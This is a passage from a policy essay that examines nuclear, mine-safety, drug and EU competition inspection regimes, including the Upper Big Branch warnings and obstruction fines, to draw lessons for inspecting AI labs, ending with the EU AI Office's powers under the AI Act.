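The NRC is keeping at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant, and they will take over some work in fields such as engineering and emergency planning from specialists who used to travel from regional offices. The commissioners ordered extra training for this, which is sensible because residents are generalists. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), inspectors will work remotely, without visiting the plant, when documents and interviews are sufficient.

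The NRC justifies the cuts by arguing that plants have become safer. King reported that events that could have led towards a serious accident had fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years, and that emergency reactor shutdowns since 2020 had occurred at about half the rate of the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. Fewer inspections cannot explain the improvement, because routine inspection hours had fallen by only about 7 percent over the period. But the figures come from plants that were inspected for some 2,000 hours a year, and they don't show how those plants would perform with 1,250. The commissioners allowed for restoring inspections if safety performance declines significantly, but some of the harm may have happened by then.

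These decisions changed the inspection program but not the wording of section 50.70. In July 2026, however, the NRC (2026) proposed to rewrite its rules on reactor licensing, oversight and siting. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026) lists Part 50, which contains the access rule, among the parts affected. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to the NRC's chairman that questioned whether the agency had adequately evaluated the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight. The letter asked for a list of every requirement the NRC had changed or expected to change.

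### Dependence on licences and fixed sites

Much of the NRC's access rule could go into a law on AI labs with few changes, because a private office for inspectors, a ban on warning colleagues about an inspector and the right to talk to staff alone aren't specific to nuclear plants. Anthropic's voluntary arrangement with METR already comes close to employee-level access.

The penalty for refusing inspection would be harder to copy. A nuclear operator tolerates a government office in its building because it cannot work without a licence, and no AI lab needs a licence to train a model or to use one internally. Unless lawmakers created one, the same access rule would rest on fines and prosecution, and judging by the figures for a single reactor, a fine may be small relative to a large company's revenue. Even the threat of losing a licence has limits, because a regulator will hesitate to close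 a plant that supplies a whole region with power, just as the FDA hesitates to block an essential drug. Fines and orders give the NRC milder options to use first.

Resident inspection also suits an industry with a small number of fixed sites. The United States has fewer than 60 sites with operating reactors, so stationing two residents at each takes little more than a hundred people. King's commitment to two residents covers only today's large plants, and the NRC has not yet decided whether newer designs need any.

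There are fewer leading AI labs than nuclear plants, so the number of inspectors needed would not be an obstacle. But the labs' work is more scattered. A lab may train a model in a data centre that belongs to another company, perhaps abroad, while its engineers connect from home. Section 50.70 binds the company that holds or seeks the licence and covers that company's records, premises and activities. Under a rule with the same wording, an inspector based at a lab's headquarters would have no clear right to enter the other company's data centre.

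Giving inspectors the same access as regular employees might also give them too little at an AI lab. The rule works at a power plant because many ordinary workers need to go almost everywhere. A lab that let only a dozen people see an unreleased model could truthfully tell an inspector that regular employees have no access to it. A law for AI labs would have to name the employees whose access inspectors should match, such as the team that trains the model or the one that monitors it.

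## Why may mine inspectors arrive unannounced?

Mine inspectors in the United States arrive unannounced because section 103 of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, or Mine Act, forbids anyone to give advance notice of an inspection. They don't need a reason to come, because the same section requires them to inspect every mine several times a year. The inspectors work for the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the Department of Labor.

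The Act replaced two laws from the 1960s that Congress had found too weak. When it passed, one miner died and 66 were injured on an average day, according to *Big Ridge, Incorporated v. Federal Mine Safety and Review* (Hamilton, 2013), a federal appeals court opinion on MSHA's powers.

### Inspections on a schedule

Section 103, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*, gives inspectors "a right of entry to, upon, or through any coal or other mine". It does not require the owner's permission, the condition that undid the drug law of 1938.

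Inspectors must examine every underground mine in its entirety at least four times a year, and every surface mine at least twice. Mines that release a lot of methane, an explosive gas, also get spot inspections of all or part of the mine:

| Methane released in 24 hours | Minimum frequency of spot inspections |
|---|---|
| More than 200,000 cubic feet | Every 15 working days |
| More than 500,000 cubic feet | Every 10 working days |
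| More than 1 million cubic feet | Every 5 working days |

The five-day interval also applies if a gas ignition or explosion has killed or seriously injured someone at the mine in the past five years, or if MSHA finds some other especially hazardous condition there.

An official who chooses which businesses to visit has to justify the choice, and a business and its investors may take a visit as a sign of suspicion. A fixed schedule avoids both problems. When every underground mine gets four visits a year, a visit doesn't suggest that anything is wrong there, and the owner can't complain of being singled out.

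The schedule also binds the agency. The NRC's commissioners could cut routine inspection of nuclear plants by more than a third on their own authority, but MSHA can't go below four complete inspections a year unless Congress changes the Act. As a result, inspectors spend time at well-run mines that they might have spent at bad ones. The Act partly makes up for this by requiring MSHA to plan additional inspections according to the hazards it finds.

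Mines receive a fixed number of inspections, but the dates can vary. Spot inspections must come at irregular intervals, and nobody may receive advance notice of an inspection for violations or imminent dangers. Only the Secretary of Health and Human Services may give advance notice, and only for visits to gather health and safety information or help write standards.

The right of entry covers "any" mine, so where inspectors may go depends on what counts as a mine. MSHA cited a truck maintenance facility, but the commission that hears mine safety disputes set the citations aside because the facility was not at an extraction site or on a road belonging to one. A federal appeals court vacated the commission's decision by two votes to one in April 2026, according to ELR's *Secretary of Labor, Mine Safety and Health Administration v. KC Transport, Inc* (2026). A law granting entry to AI labs would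 invite similar disputes over rented data centres and contractors' offices.

### What miners can do

A representative chosen by the miners and one from the company may walk with the inspector. If the miners' representative works at the mine, the company must pay their normal wages for that time. If the miners have no representative, the inspector must consult a reasonable number of them about safety. Someone who works there can therefore tell an inspector new to the mine which parts to look at closely.

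Miners can also start an inspection. A miners' representative, or any miner at a mine without one, has a right to an immediate inspection if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is a violation or an imminent danger. The complaint must be written and signed, but the copy that goes to the company leaves out the names. If inspectors find nothing wrong, MSHA must tell the complainant in writing. At an AI lab, an equivalent right would let an engineer who saw a dangerous experiment bring in inspectors without first persuading a manager or a journalist.

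After an accident, the company must preserve the evidence, investigate the cause and keep records that inspectors can see. If someone has died, or is injured or trapped in a way that could be fatal, it must notify MSHA within 15 minutes of realising this. State AI laws impose no such duty to preserve evidence, as LaRoche pointed out.

### What a refusal costs

If a company refuses an inspection, the inspector can issue a citation, a written notice that describes the violation and sets a deadline for correcting it. The civil penalty can reach $90,649, according to MSHA's *Existing and Inflation-Adjusted Penalties*. If the company still refuses after the deadline, it may owe up to $9,820 more for each day. These 2025 amounts remain in force because the Department of Labor (2026) cancelled the 2026 adjustment. The law ties each year's adjustment to the October consumer price index, which the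 government did not publish in 2025 because of a lapse in funding.

Turning away an inspector would probably not count as a "flagrant" violation, which carries a higher maximum penalty of $332,376. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* defines flagrant violations as reckless or repeated failures to fix a known breach of a safety standard that caused, or could have caused, death or serious injury.

Under section 108 (U.S. Code, 2024), the government can also seek a court injunction against a mine operator who refuses to admit inspectors, withholds records or information, or "interferes with, hinders, or delays" an inspection.

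In 2023, the government sought an injunction against Alaska Goldmine LLC, which had denied inspectors entry to its Pedro Creek Mine. According to Hall Approved's *Su v. Alaska Goldmine LLC*, the government argued that it needed the injunction to complete the two inspections a year that Congress requires at surface mines. This argument didn't depend on evidence about conditions at the mine. The government also asked the court to stop the company from threatening inspectors. The court's order ran until July 2024 or until the company fully complied, according to Whitcomb Law's *MSHA's Injunction Against Alaska Goldmine*.

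Unlike drug law, the Mine Act does not list refusing entry as a crime in itself. But a company commits a crime if it knowingly disobeys certain orders issued after the refusal, including an order in a final decision upholding a citation. A first conviction carries up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, and managers who knowingly authorised the disobedience face the same punishment.

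Giving advance notice, by contrast, is a crime from the start. Section 110 applies to "any person", so it covers officials who tip off a mine as well as guards at its gate, and it allows up to six months in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. It makes some sense to treat a warning more severely than a refusal. A refusal is obvious, and a judge can order the company to let the inspector in. After a successful warning, workers tidy up the mine before the inspector sees it. The inspector may never find out, and a court order can't restore the earlier conditions.

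### The warnings at Upper Big Branch

On April 5, 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners and injured two at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, which was run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. In *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*, MSHA's investigation report, Page, Watkins and colleagues concluded that methane caught fire at a coal-cutting machine and caused a small explosion, which set off coal dust and sent flames through the northern part of the mine. Mines spread crushed stone, or rock dust, to keep coal dust from burning. More than 78 percent of the investigators' 1,803 dust samples contained too little incombustible material to meet the legal standard.

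MSHA had inspected the mine often before the explosion. In the 15 months before April 2010, its inspectors spent about 2,070 hours there on regular inspections and issued more than 500 citations. They also made 40 spot inspections. Three days before the explosion, MSHA put the mine on the five-day schedule because it was releasing more than a million cubic feet of methane a day.

But the inspectors seldom saw how the mine normally ran. When they arrived on the property, a security guard alerted the dispatcher, who called the foremen underground. One dispatcher testified that this happened "every time". Several said that senior managers had told them to pass on the warnings and that there would be consequences if they didn't.

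Crews who were warned of an inspection used the time to spread rock dust and tighten the curtains that direct fresh air. Managers sent extra air to the section where the inspector was heading. This left less air for miners working elsewhere, so the warning could make other parts of the mine more dangerous during the inspection. If a crew couldn't fix a hazard in time, the foreman stopped production, and the inspector saw an idle section.

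A complete inspection of this mine could take more than 500 hours on site, so the miners must often have known that one was under way. But they were not supposed to know when the inspector would arrive on a particular day or which section would be inspected next. A few minutes' notice was enough to defeat the purpose of a routine visit.

The Act's other safeguards also failed. MSHA had received no complaint from the mine's workers since June 2006, and miners testified that they kept quiet because they expected to lose their jobs if they complained. The company recorded some hazards only in a second set of books that it didn't show to inspectors, and it underreported injuries. For 2009, it reported a rate of 5.81 for injuries that caused missed workdays. The audited rate was 10.24, and the national rate for similar mines was 4.04.

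The investigators worked for the agency whose inspectors had failed to prevent the disaster, so they had a motive to emphasise concealment. However, MSHA later said that three independent reports had corroborated its findings, and the evidence of the warnings also held up in a criminal trial. Hamilton notes that an error in MSHA's own computer system kept the mine out of a category for closer scrutiny in the year before the explosion, despite the mine's record. The warnings also did not hide everything, since inspectors had cited the mine 49 times since January 2009 over combustible material and inadequate rock dust. Nobody can say whether inspectors who arrived without warning would have prevented the explosion.

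### The security chief's conviction

Hughie Elbert Stover had been the mine's chief of security since 1999. On management's instructions, he had his guards announce inspectors' arrivals over the radio, which miners underground could hear. In November 2010 he told federal investigators that the guards did not do this. Two months later he ordered a guard to throw away the security records, which included notes of inspectors' arrivals. The guard told a grand jury about the order, and FBI agents found the papers in a dumpster that had not been emptied (Cogburn, 2012, *United States of America v. Hughie Elbert Stover*).

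A jury convicted Stover in October 2011 of making false statements and trying to destroy documents. He received three years in prison and a $20,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Mine Security Chief Sentenced to Three Years in Prison* (2012). The Mine Act would have allowed at most six months in prison for the warnings themselves.

Prosecutors charged more senior people with conspiracy. The mine's superintendent, Gary May, pleaded guilty to conspiring to impede MSHA's enforcement and was sentenced to 21 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Upper Big Branch Mine Superintendent Sentenced To Prison*. ISHN's *Former Massey official sentenced to 42 months in prison* reports that another Massey official, Hughart, received that sentence for crimes that included a conspiracy to circumvent inspections.

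### Taking control of the phones

After the explosion MSHA began "impact inspections", extra visits to mines with repeated violations. It also began to enforce the ban on advance notice more actively. Inspectors adopted a technique called "capture the phones", in which one of them stays on the surface and monitors every call while the others go underground, according to Pit & Quarry's *What qualifies as 'advance notice' under the Mine Act?*

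The government also took mines to court over warnings of inspections. It sued Rosebud Mining in December 2010 over two mines in Pennsylvania and won a preliminary injunction, according to the Department of Labor's *Federal judge hands down preliminary injunction against Rosebud Mining Co. in Pennsylvania*. In June 2011 another court barred CAM Mining in Kentucky from alerting underground crews "by any means of communication", as ISHN's *Angry over heads up, MSHA takes CAM Mining to court* (2011) reports. A mine that violates such an injunction by warning crews again can be held in contempt of court.

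The warnings continued anyway. *Sixth Circuit Affirms Commission's Finding of Advance Notice of MSHA Inspection* (Oakley, 2022) describes an April 2012 inspection of a Kentucky mine run by KenAmerican Resources. After an anonymous complaint, inspectors took control of the phones at both entrances. An inspector heard a miner underground ask whether there was "company outside", and the dispatcher said there was. MSHA treated the exchange as a coded warning and cited the company.

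KenAmerican fought the citation for ten years. It disputed whether the ban applied to mine operators and raised a free-speech claim under the First Amendment. In May 2022 the appeals court unanimously ruled against it. According to Midpage, the penalty was $18,742, which is very little for ten years of litigation, but the ruling will make the next such case easier for MSHA.

Inspectors can prevent warnings by taking control of a mine's phones because few lines connect the mine to the surface. The staff of an AI lab carry their own phones and use several messaging services, so an inspector could not monitor them all. A ban on warnings at a lab would have to rely on punishment afterwards, which would require a duty to keep the messages that would prove the offence, much as the guards' notes helped to convict Stover.

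### Miners' medical records

MSHA uses injury figures to decide which mines need closer scrutiny, but the mines supply those figures, and Upper Big Branch reported a false injury rate. In October 2010 MSHA told 39 mines to let inspectors see a year's payroll and medical records relating to work injuries and illnesses. It chose them because their reported injuries seemed suspiciously mild given the rest of their safety records.

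Medical records can reveal injuries that a mine left out of its reports. Payroll records can reveal overstated hours, which lower a mine's injury rate because the rate is the number of injuries divided by hours worked.

When two mine operators refused, inspectors issued citations that gave them 15 minutes to comply, and MSHA later imposed a penalty of $4,000 a day on one mine. The operators went to court in *Big Ridge*, and a group of miners joined them to defend their own privacy.

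The miners had a serious argument, because a doctor's note about a back injury may also mention conditions unrelated to work, and a mine might hand over a whole file to avoid sorting it. The miners, whom the Act was supposed to protect, had no say in the matter.

Hamilton, writing for the court, acknowledged "the gravity of this concern" but ruled for MSHA in April 2013. The opinion gives three main reasons why the demand did not violate the miners' privacy:

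- MSHA needed the records to check the injury reports, and that need outweighed the miners' interest in keeping them private.
- The records were already in the employer's hands.
- Federal privacy law forbids MSHA's staff to disclose them without good reason, and the Department of Labor had adopted training and rules to prevent leaks.

The operators mainly objected that inspectors had no warrant. The Supreme Court had upheld physical inspections of mines without warrants in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), but Hamilton treated the demand for records as a subpoena, since the mines would search their own files. Such a demand must be limited, relevant and specific. This one covered a single year and listed the types of record required.

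The operators also complained that daily penalties built up before any court had ruled on whether the demand was lawful. Hamilton answered that they could get a hearing and ask for a delay, and that the penalties were discretionary. MSHA had suspended the penalties during the first hearing. A mining company could therefore challenge a demand at less risk than a drug maker that defies the FDA.

Another appeals court extended MSHA's access to personnel files in 2017. Hopkins County Coal had fired a miner, and an investigator looking into possible discrimination asked for the files of other workers disciplined for the same conduct in the previous five years. The court upheld the demand even though MSHA had not first identified a basis for a discrimination claim, according to Justia's *Hopkins County Coal v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (2017). An inspector with a similar power at an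 AI lab could check whether an engineer who lost a job after raising a safety concern had been treated more harshly than colleagues who engaged in the same conduct but had not raised concerns.

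## What penalty makes refusal unprofitable?

A firm gains by refusing an inspection when hiding what inspectors would find saves it more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay. Suppose a company expects inspectors to find a violation that would cost it $50 million. The fine for refusing is $100 million, but the company thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the regulator will impose it. Refusing then costs $25 million on average, so the company is better off refusing. The regulator could change that by raising the fine above $200 million, or by raising the chance of the $100 million fine above one in two.

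*Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) derives the same kind of condition for companies that under-report their profits. Let α be the chance of an audit, and suppose a company caught by one pays π times the tax it tried to avoid. Its expected gain from cheating is (1 − πα) times that tax, which falls to zero when α reaches 1/π. With a penalty of four times the tax, the authority needs to audit one such report in four to remove the gain.

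An open refusal happens in front of the inspector, so the chance of being penalized for it depends mostly on whether the regulator is willing to impose the penalty and whether a court upholds it. Secret obstruction, such as deleting messages or phoning a warning to a control room, is more like tax evasion, because it stays hidden until someone finds it. If inspectors notice only one deletion in ten, the fine has to be ten times as large as it would be if they noticed every one to deter equally well.

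Regulators will find it hard to estimate what a firm gains by refusing, since only the firm knows what it is hiding. An AI lab might refuse to avoid a fine, or to keep using a powerful model in its own research for another month. That month could be worth more than any penalty for refusal that lawmakers wrote into a statute years earlier.

### Treating refusal as evidence

Adverse inference reduces the gain from refusing instead of raising the penalty. The regulator treats a refusal as evidence that the firm is hiding the worst. Suppose a regulator must decide whether a lab may keep using a new model internally, and the lab won't let inspectors see the test results. If the regulator presumes that the model is safe, the lab can keep using it by withholding bad results. If the regulator presumes that the tests went badly and orders the lab to stop, a lab with bad results gains nothing by hiding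 them, and a lab with good results has a strong reason to show them.

The pressure to admit inspectors spreads from the best labs to the others. If the regulator assumes that every silent lab is about average, labs that are better than average will invite inspectors in to prove it. The labs that are still silent are then worse on average, so the regulator lowers its opinion of them, and the best of those now has a reason to invite inspectors in too. In theory this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst lab is still silent.

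In practice it may stop much earlier, because a lab with excellent results may refuse inspection for fear of leaking trade secrets, which makes its refusal poor evidence about safety. Inferring bad results from refusal also leaves the worst lab no worse off than an honest inspection would, so the law still needs some penalty for refusal. But that penalty can be smaller, because it no longer has to outweigh the whole value of secrecy.

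The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which covers companies subsidised by governments outside the EU, includes a mild version of adverse inference. If a company withholds information, the European Commission may decide the case on the "facts available", and the company may do worse than if it had cooperated. Houthoff's *New step in FSR enforcement* (2026) describes the first obstruction case under the regulation, against the online retailer Temu. Officials inspected Temu's Dublin premises without warning in December 2025. In July 2026 the Commission provisionally concluded that Temu had failed to provide certain records and information about its organisation and IT systems. Temu maintains that it complied fully, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese online retailer Temu hit with EU charges for not cooperating* (2026).

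US drug law goes beyond inference, because section 501(j) applies even if the manufacturer proves that the drug is pure.

### Four penalties for one company

The example below is a hypothetical AI lab with an annual turnover of $30 billion that refuses an inspection. The 3 percent fine matches the AI Act's ceiling for providers of general-purpose AI models, and the fixed amounts are illustrative.

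| Penalty | Cost of refusing for one day | Cost of refusing for a year | Grows with the firm? | Grows with the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off fine of $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | No | No |
| Daily fine of $250,000 | $250,000 | About $91 million | No | Yes |
| One-off fine of 3% of turnover | $900 million | $900 million | Yes | No |
| Loss of the right to sell in every market | About $82 million in sales | $30 billion in sales | Yes | Yes |

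For a short refusal, the turnover fine is the harshest penalty. The sales ban costs the lab more from the eleventh day, but the daily fine of $250,000 would take almost ten years to add up to as much as the turnover fine. The lab takes in $250,000 in under five minutes. If its turnover doubled, the turnover fine and the cost of the ban would double too, but the fixed amounts would stay the same until lawmakers raised them.

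Once the lab has paid a one-off fine, however large, further refusal costs it nothing more unless the regulator can make a fresh demand and fine it again. Lawmakers can avoid this by setting a daily fine as a share of turnover. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation allows a periodic penalty of 5 percent of average daily turnover, as Houthoff notes. For this lab, that would be about $4.1 million a day, or $1.5 billion a year. Some US AI bills also use daily fines, but in fixed amounts.

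Lost sales overstate the cost of a ban, because a company that sells less also spends less. But customers who leave may not come back, which adds to the cost. Turnover is also a poor guide to what some labs can afford. A young lab with billions from investors and $50 million in sales would pay $1.5 million under a fine set simply at 3 percent of turnover. A ban on selling a model also costs a lab nothing if it uses the model only internally. To affect internal use, the penalty must also take away the right to operate the model, much as a nuclear operator can lose its licence to run a reactor.

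### Fines for obstructing EU inspections

The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its annual turnover for joining a cartel, but only up to 1 percent for obstructing the inspection that might expose the cartel. A guilty company may be tempted to risk the smaller fine to escape the larger one. In the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024), officials wrote that fines for tampering must be high enough that this gamble "does not pay off". The same document gives the size of four fines relative to turnover:

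| Company | Conduct during the inspection | Fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON (2008) | Broken seal | €38 million | 0.14% |
| Suez Environnement and Lyonnaise des Eaux (2011) | Broken seal | €8 million | 0.065% |
| Energetický a průmyslový holding and EP Investment Advisors | Use of a blocked email account and diversion of incoming email | €2.5 million | 0.25% |
| International Flavors & Fragrances (2024) | Deleted WhatsApp messages | €15.9 million | 0.15% |

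The largest of these, as a share of turnover, was a quarter of the legal maximum.

In May 2006, European Commission inspectors looking for evidence of a cartel at E.ON's offices in Munich ran out of time, so they locked the documents they had selected in a room and put an adhesive seal on the door. The next morning the seal showed the word "VOID", a sign that someone had peeled it off and stuck it back. E.ON suggested several possible causes, including a cleaner, vibrations and humidity. It had also argued that the Commission held the only key, but 20 keys to the room turned out to be in circulation, according to the Commission's account of the case, reproduced by EUbusiness.

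The inspectors had not yet listed and copied all the documents, so nobody could tell whether any were missing. The Commission did not have to prove that any were, and it could fine E.ON for negligence as well as for acting on purpose. E.ON fought the fine until November 2012, when it lost its final appeal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-89/11 P E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012) held that a company can't discredit a seal merely by suggesting it might have been defective. It also held that a fine of €38 million was not excessive, given that a proven cartel could have cost E.ON 10 percent of its turnover.

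The same comparison suggests that the fine was too low to deter a guilty company. The fine was 0.14 percent of turnover, while the maximum cartel fine is 10 percent, so a company could expect to save money by breaking a seal if removing documents cut its chance of the maximum fine by more than 1.4 percentage points. The Commission said it had not set a higher fine because it had never before fined anyone for breaking a seal.

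The case of International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), a US company, can be compared with a cartel fine that the European Commission actually imposed. During an inspection in March 2023, a senior employee learned that he was a target and deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. Inspectors noticed when they examined his phone and recovered most or possibly all of the relevant messages. According to the Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision* (2024), the deletion merited a fine of 0.3 percent of turnover. The Commission halved this because IFF had admitted the deletion on the spot, helped to restore the messages and accepted liability. It did not increase the fine for duration, because deleting messages takes only a moment.

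In November 2026 the Commission fined IFF €81.92 million for the cartel itself, according to The Brussels Times' *Commission fines perfume giants €471.9 million for price-fixing* (2026). The fine for deleting evidence was about a fifth of that. The maximum fine for the deletion, 1 percent of turnover, would have been about €106 million, more than IFF's cartel fine but less than the company would have owed without its reductions for cooperating and settling. Even the maximum might therefore have been less than IFF stood to gain from a successful deletion.

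But a regulator that always imposed the maximum penalty would give companies no reason to confess. IFF and the two other members of the cartel applied for leniency after the surprise inspections, as EUbusiness' *EU fines international fragrance cartel €471.9m for breaching antitrust rules* (2026) reports.

Other recent fines have also been modest. A Finnish court fined the care company Attendo €1.5 million over an employee's deleted WhatsApp messages, although the competition authority had asked for €4.4 million, according to Plesner's *Uptick in fines for obstruction of dawn raids*. The Commission's first fine for incomplete written answers in a cartel investigation was about €172,000, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Imposes First Fine for Incomplete Information in Antitrust Probe* (2025). The Commission fined the building-materials company Kingspan much more, €40 million,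 for incorrect and misleading information in a merger case, according to The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €40m penalty for false claims in construction sector merger* (2026).

Hungarian authorities fined a Volvo subsidiary $619,000 for an apparent delay in handing over encryption keys, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The case is especially relevant to AI labs, which keep much of their evidence in encrypted form. A&O Shearman also describes a Hong Kong employee who received two months in prison for destroying and concealing documents during an inspection. Personal liability of that kind may do more than a company fine to deter a manager from deleting messages that incriminate him.

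### Evidence on inspections and surprise

The European cases show how much regulators fined companies for obstruction they discovered, but nobody knows how many companies the fines deterred or how many deletions inspectors missed. Researchers have better evidence on the effects of inspections.

California's workplace safety regulator used to choose some employers for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen, using data from high-injury industries from 1996 to 2006. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. There was no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

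The US Department of Labor rated this evidence "moderate" in a review. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew firms to inspect, so they built a comparison group by matching firms by characteristics such as industry and region. The two groups followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes the result more believable. The researchers also counted attempted visits as inspections, so an employer who turned officials away would appear in the data as inspected.

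The same three researchers later studied a large randomised trial of federal inspections at US workplaces with injury rates two to four times the average, according to Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic funder. Random assignment removes the doubt about the comparison group. But the trial varied whether employers were due for an inspection, and the penalty for refusing one was the same for all of them.

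There is less evidence on surprise inspections, and much of it comes from the FDA's inspections of drug factories in India. Factories that got advance notice often arranged the investigators' travel. Investigators described hotel upgrades and golf outings, according to Katherine Eban's McGraw Center article *Americans Need Generic Drugs. But Can They Trust Them?*. In 2013 the new head of the FDA's India office, Altaf Lal, proposed a pilot programme in which every inspection would be unannounced or at short notice.

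Newsweek (2019) reports that the FDA booked travel for its first surprise visit, in January 2014, through the US embassy because staff in the FDA's India office had been leaking plans to the industry. The investigators were due on a Monday but went on Sunday because they feared the factory had heard they were coming. They expected a quiet laboratory but found dozens of workers backdating documents, according to a passage by Eban quoted on the blog Chemjobber (2019). The episode shows what a factory can hide when it is warned, but a single case can't establish how much difference surprise makes on average.

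GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later pressed the FDA to give its next pilot measurable objectives and a method for judging the results. The FDA began that pilot in India in March 2022 and evaluated the first phase in April 2023.

Simple comparisons of foreign and American factories conflict, so a careful design is necessary. Xtalks' *Unannounced FDA Inspections Expand Abroad* reports that foreign sites had more than twice as many serious deficiencies, even though they usually got advance notice. But GAO found similar levels of deficiencies at home and abroad in fiscal years 2018 to 2020, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Evaluating FDA's Foreign Mfg Inspections*. These figures depend on both which factories the FDA chooses to visit and how much warning it gives.

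The FDA stopped most onsite inspections for a time during the pandemic, which provided another test. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) describes an analysis, led by the economist Emily Cuddy, of inspections and their outcomes in five foreign regions from 2012 to 2022. Her team concluded that the pause may have harmed drug quality.

This research measures the effects of inspections, including unannounced ones, but not how large a penalty must be to deter refusal. It is still relevant because a penalty for refusing inspections is useful only if the inspections are useful. A direct test might compare how often drug factories refused inspectors before and after Congress added the ban on sales in 2012, but none of these studies does that.

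Refusals are also rare where penalties are severe, so researchers have few cases to study. In the tax model, the best enforcement policy collects no penalties, because every company the authority audits has reported truthfully. If a regulator has no refusals on record, that may be because its penalties deter them or because the firms had nothing to hide.

### When regulators hesitate

A drastic penalty deters little if firms expect the regulator never to use it, and officials may well be reluctant to close a major company over one refused inspection.

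Game theorists have found that raising a fine may not reduce violations. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes this "paradox of penalties". Suppose a firm gains $10 million by secretly breaking a rule. If the fine is $20 million, inspectors have to catch the firm half the time to deter it. If the fine is $100 million, one time in ten is enough. Inspectors who find visits burdensome will respond to the higher fine by making fewer of them, and in the simplest model the firm breaks the rule as often as before. People in laboratory experiments did inspect less when punishments were higher, but offenders responded to the punishments more than the model predicts. The Mine Act avoids much of this problem by fixing a minimum number of inspections.

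Deterrence can also fade with time. In the model from *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), each missed audit makes a firm more confident that the inspector cannot or will not act. Greater willingness to audit may not restore deterrence if the firm still doubts that the inspector can complete an audit. Firms would probably reason the same way about a sales ban that no regulator had ever imposed.

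Severe penalties can also hit firms that did nothing wrong, such as a lab whose faulty badge system delays an inspector. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) treats deterrence as the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so frequent checks with modest penalties can deter as well as rare checks with harsh ones. Frequent checks cost more, but the paper also assumes that the harm to a wrongly accused party grows faster than the penalty, which is a reason not to rely on rare, harsh punishments.

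Graduated penalties partly answer this objection. The hypothetical lab might have 24 hours to admit inspectors, then pay 5 percent of its daily turnover for each day of refusal. It would lose the right to operate the model in question after ten days and the right to sell anything after thirty. Each step is only somewhat worse than the one before, so the regulator can impose it without seeming reckless, and a lab with an innocent explanation has time to give it. The NRC's powers allow similar escalation.

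The drawback of going step by step is delay. Ten days at 5 percent would cost this lab about $41 million, and it might gladly pay that to finish an experiment or delete the logs. A law with graduated steps therefore needs a duty to preserve evidence from the moment the lab learns of the inspection, as EU competition law already requires. It could also set dates on which each step takes effect automatically, so that a hesitant official would have to intervene to stop the penalty.

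## What can the EU's AI Office demand?

The AI Office can demand documents from a model's developer, test the model with as much access as the developer's own staff have, and ask the developer to withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But officials have no right to enter a building to inspect a model. A July 2026 amendment gave them a right of entry only for certain products built on models, and only at premises inside the EU.

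The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. An AI system is the product itself. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT model that writes its answers is a general-purpose model. A company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market is its provider. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the Act treats any reference to the office as a reference to the Commission.

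### Powers over models

Four articles of the amended Act set out what the Commission may require from the provider of a general-purpose model.

Under *Article 91*, the Commission may send a provider a formal request for information. It may ask for the documentation that the Act already requires the provider to draw up, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. It can also require written answers to its questions, whereas the FDA's power to demand records covers only what a company has already written down. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

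*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, for either of two reasons:

- It wants to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, and the information it got under Article 91 was insufficient.
- It wants to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause.

For a compliance check, the office therefore has to ask for documents before it asks for access to the model. It can investigate systemic risk without asking for documents first, and without suspecting that the provider has broken any rule. The Act provides for these investigations "in particular" after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, which leaves room for other reasons. In both cases the AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives, but it doesn't need the board's agreement.

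Under *Article 93*, the Commission may then ask the provider to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, withdrawal, the most drastic measure, need only be necessary and appropriate. If the provider offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

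Under Article 101, the Commission can enforce these powers by fining a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies whether the provider breaks one of the Act's substantive rules, ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or fails to take a measure the Commission has requested. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

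Article 101 has its own rules for providers of general-purpose models. They include no lower ceiling for withholding documents, like the one in Article 99(5) of 1 percent or €7.5 million for giving authorities incorrect information.

The single ceiling avoids a weakness of EU competition law, where the maximum fine for obstructing an inspection is a tenth of the maximum for a cartel. A model provider can't lower its maximum fine by hiding evidence. The €15 million figure sets the maximum for any company with turnover below €500 million. For the young lab with $50 million in sales, it raises the possible fine roughly tenfold.

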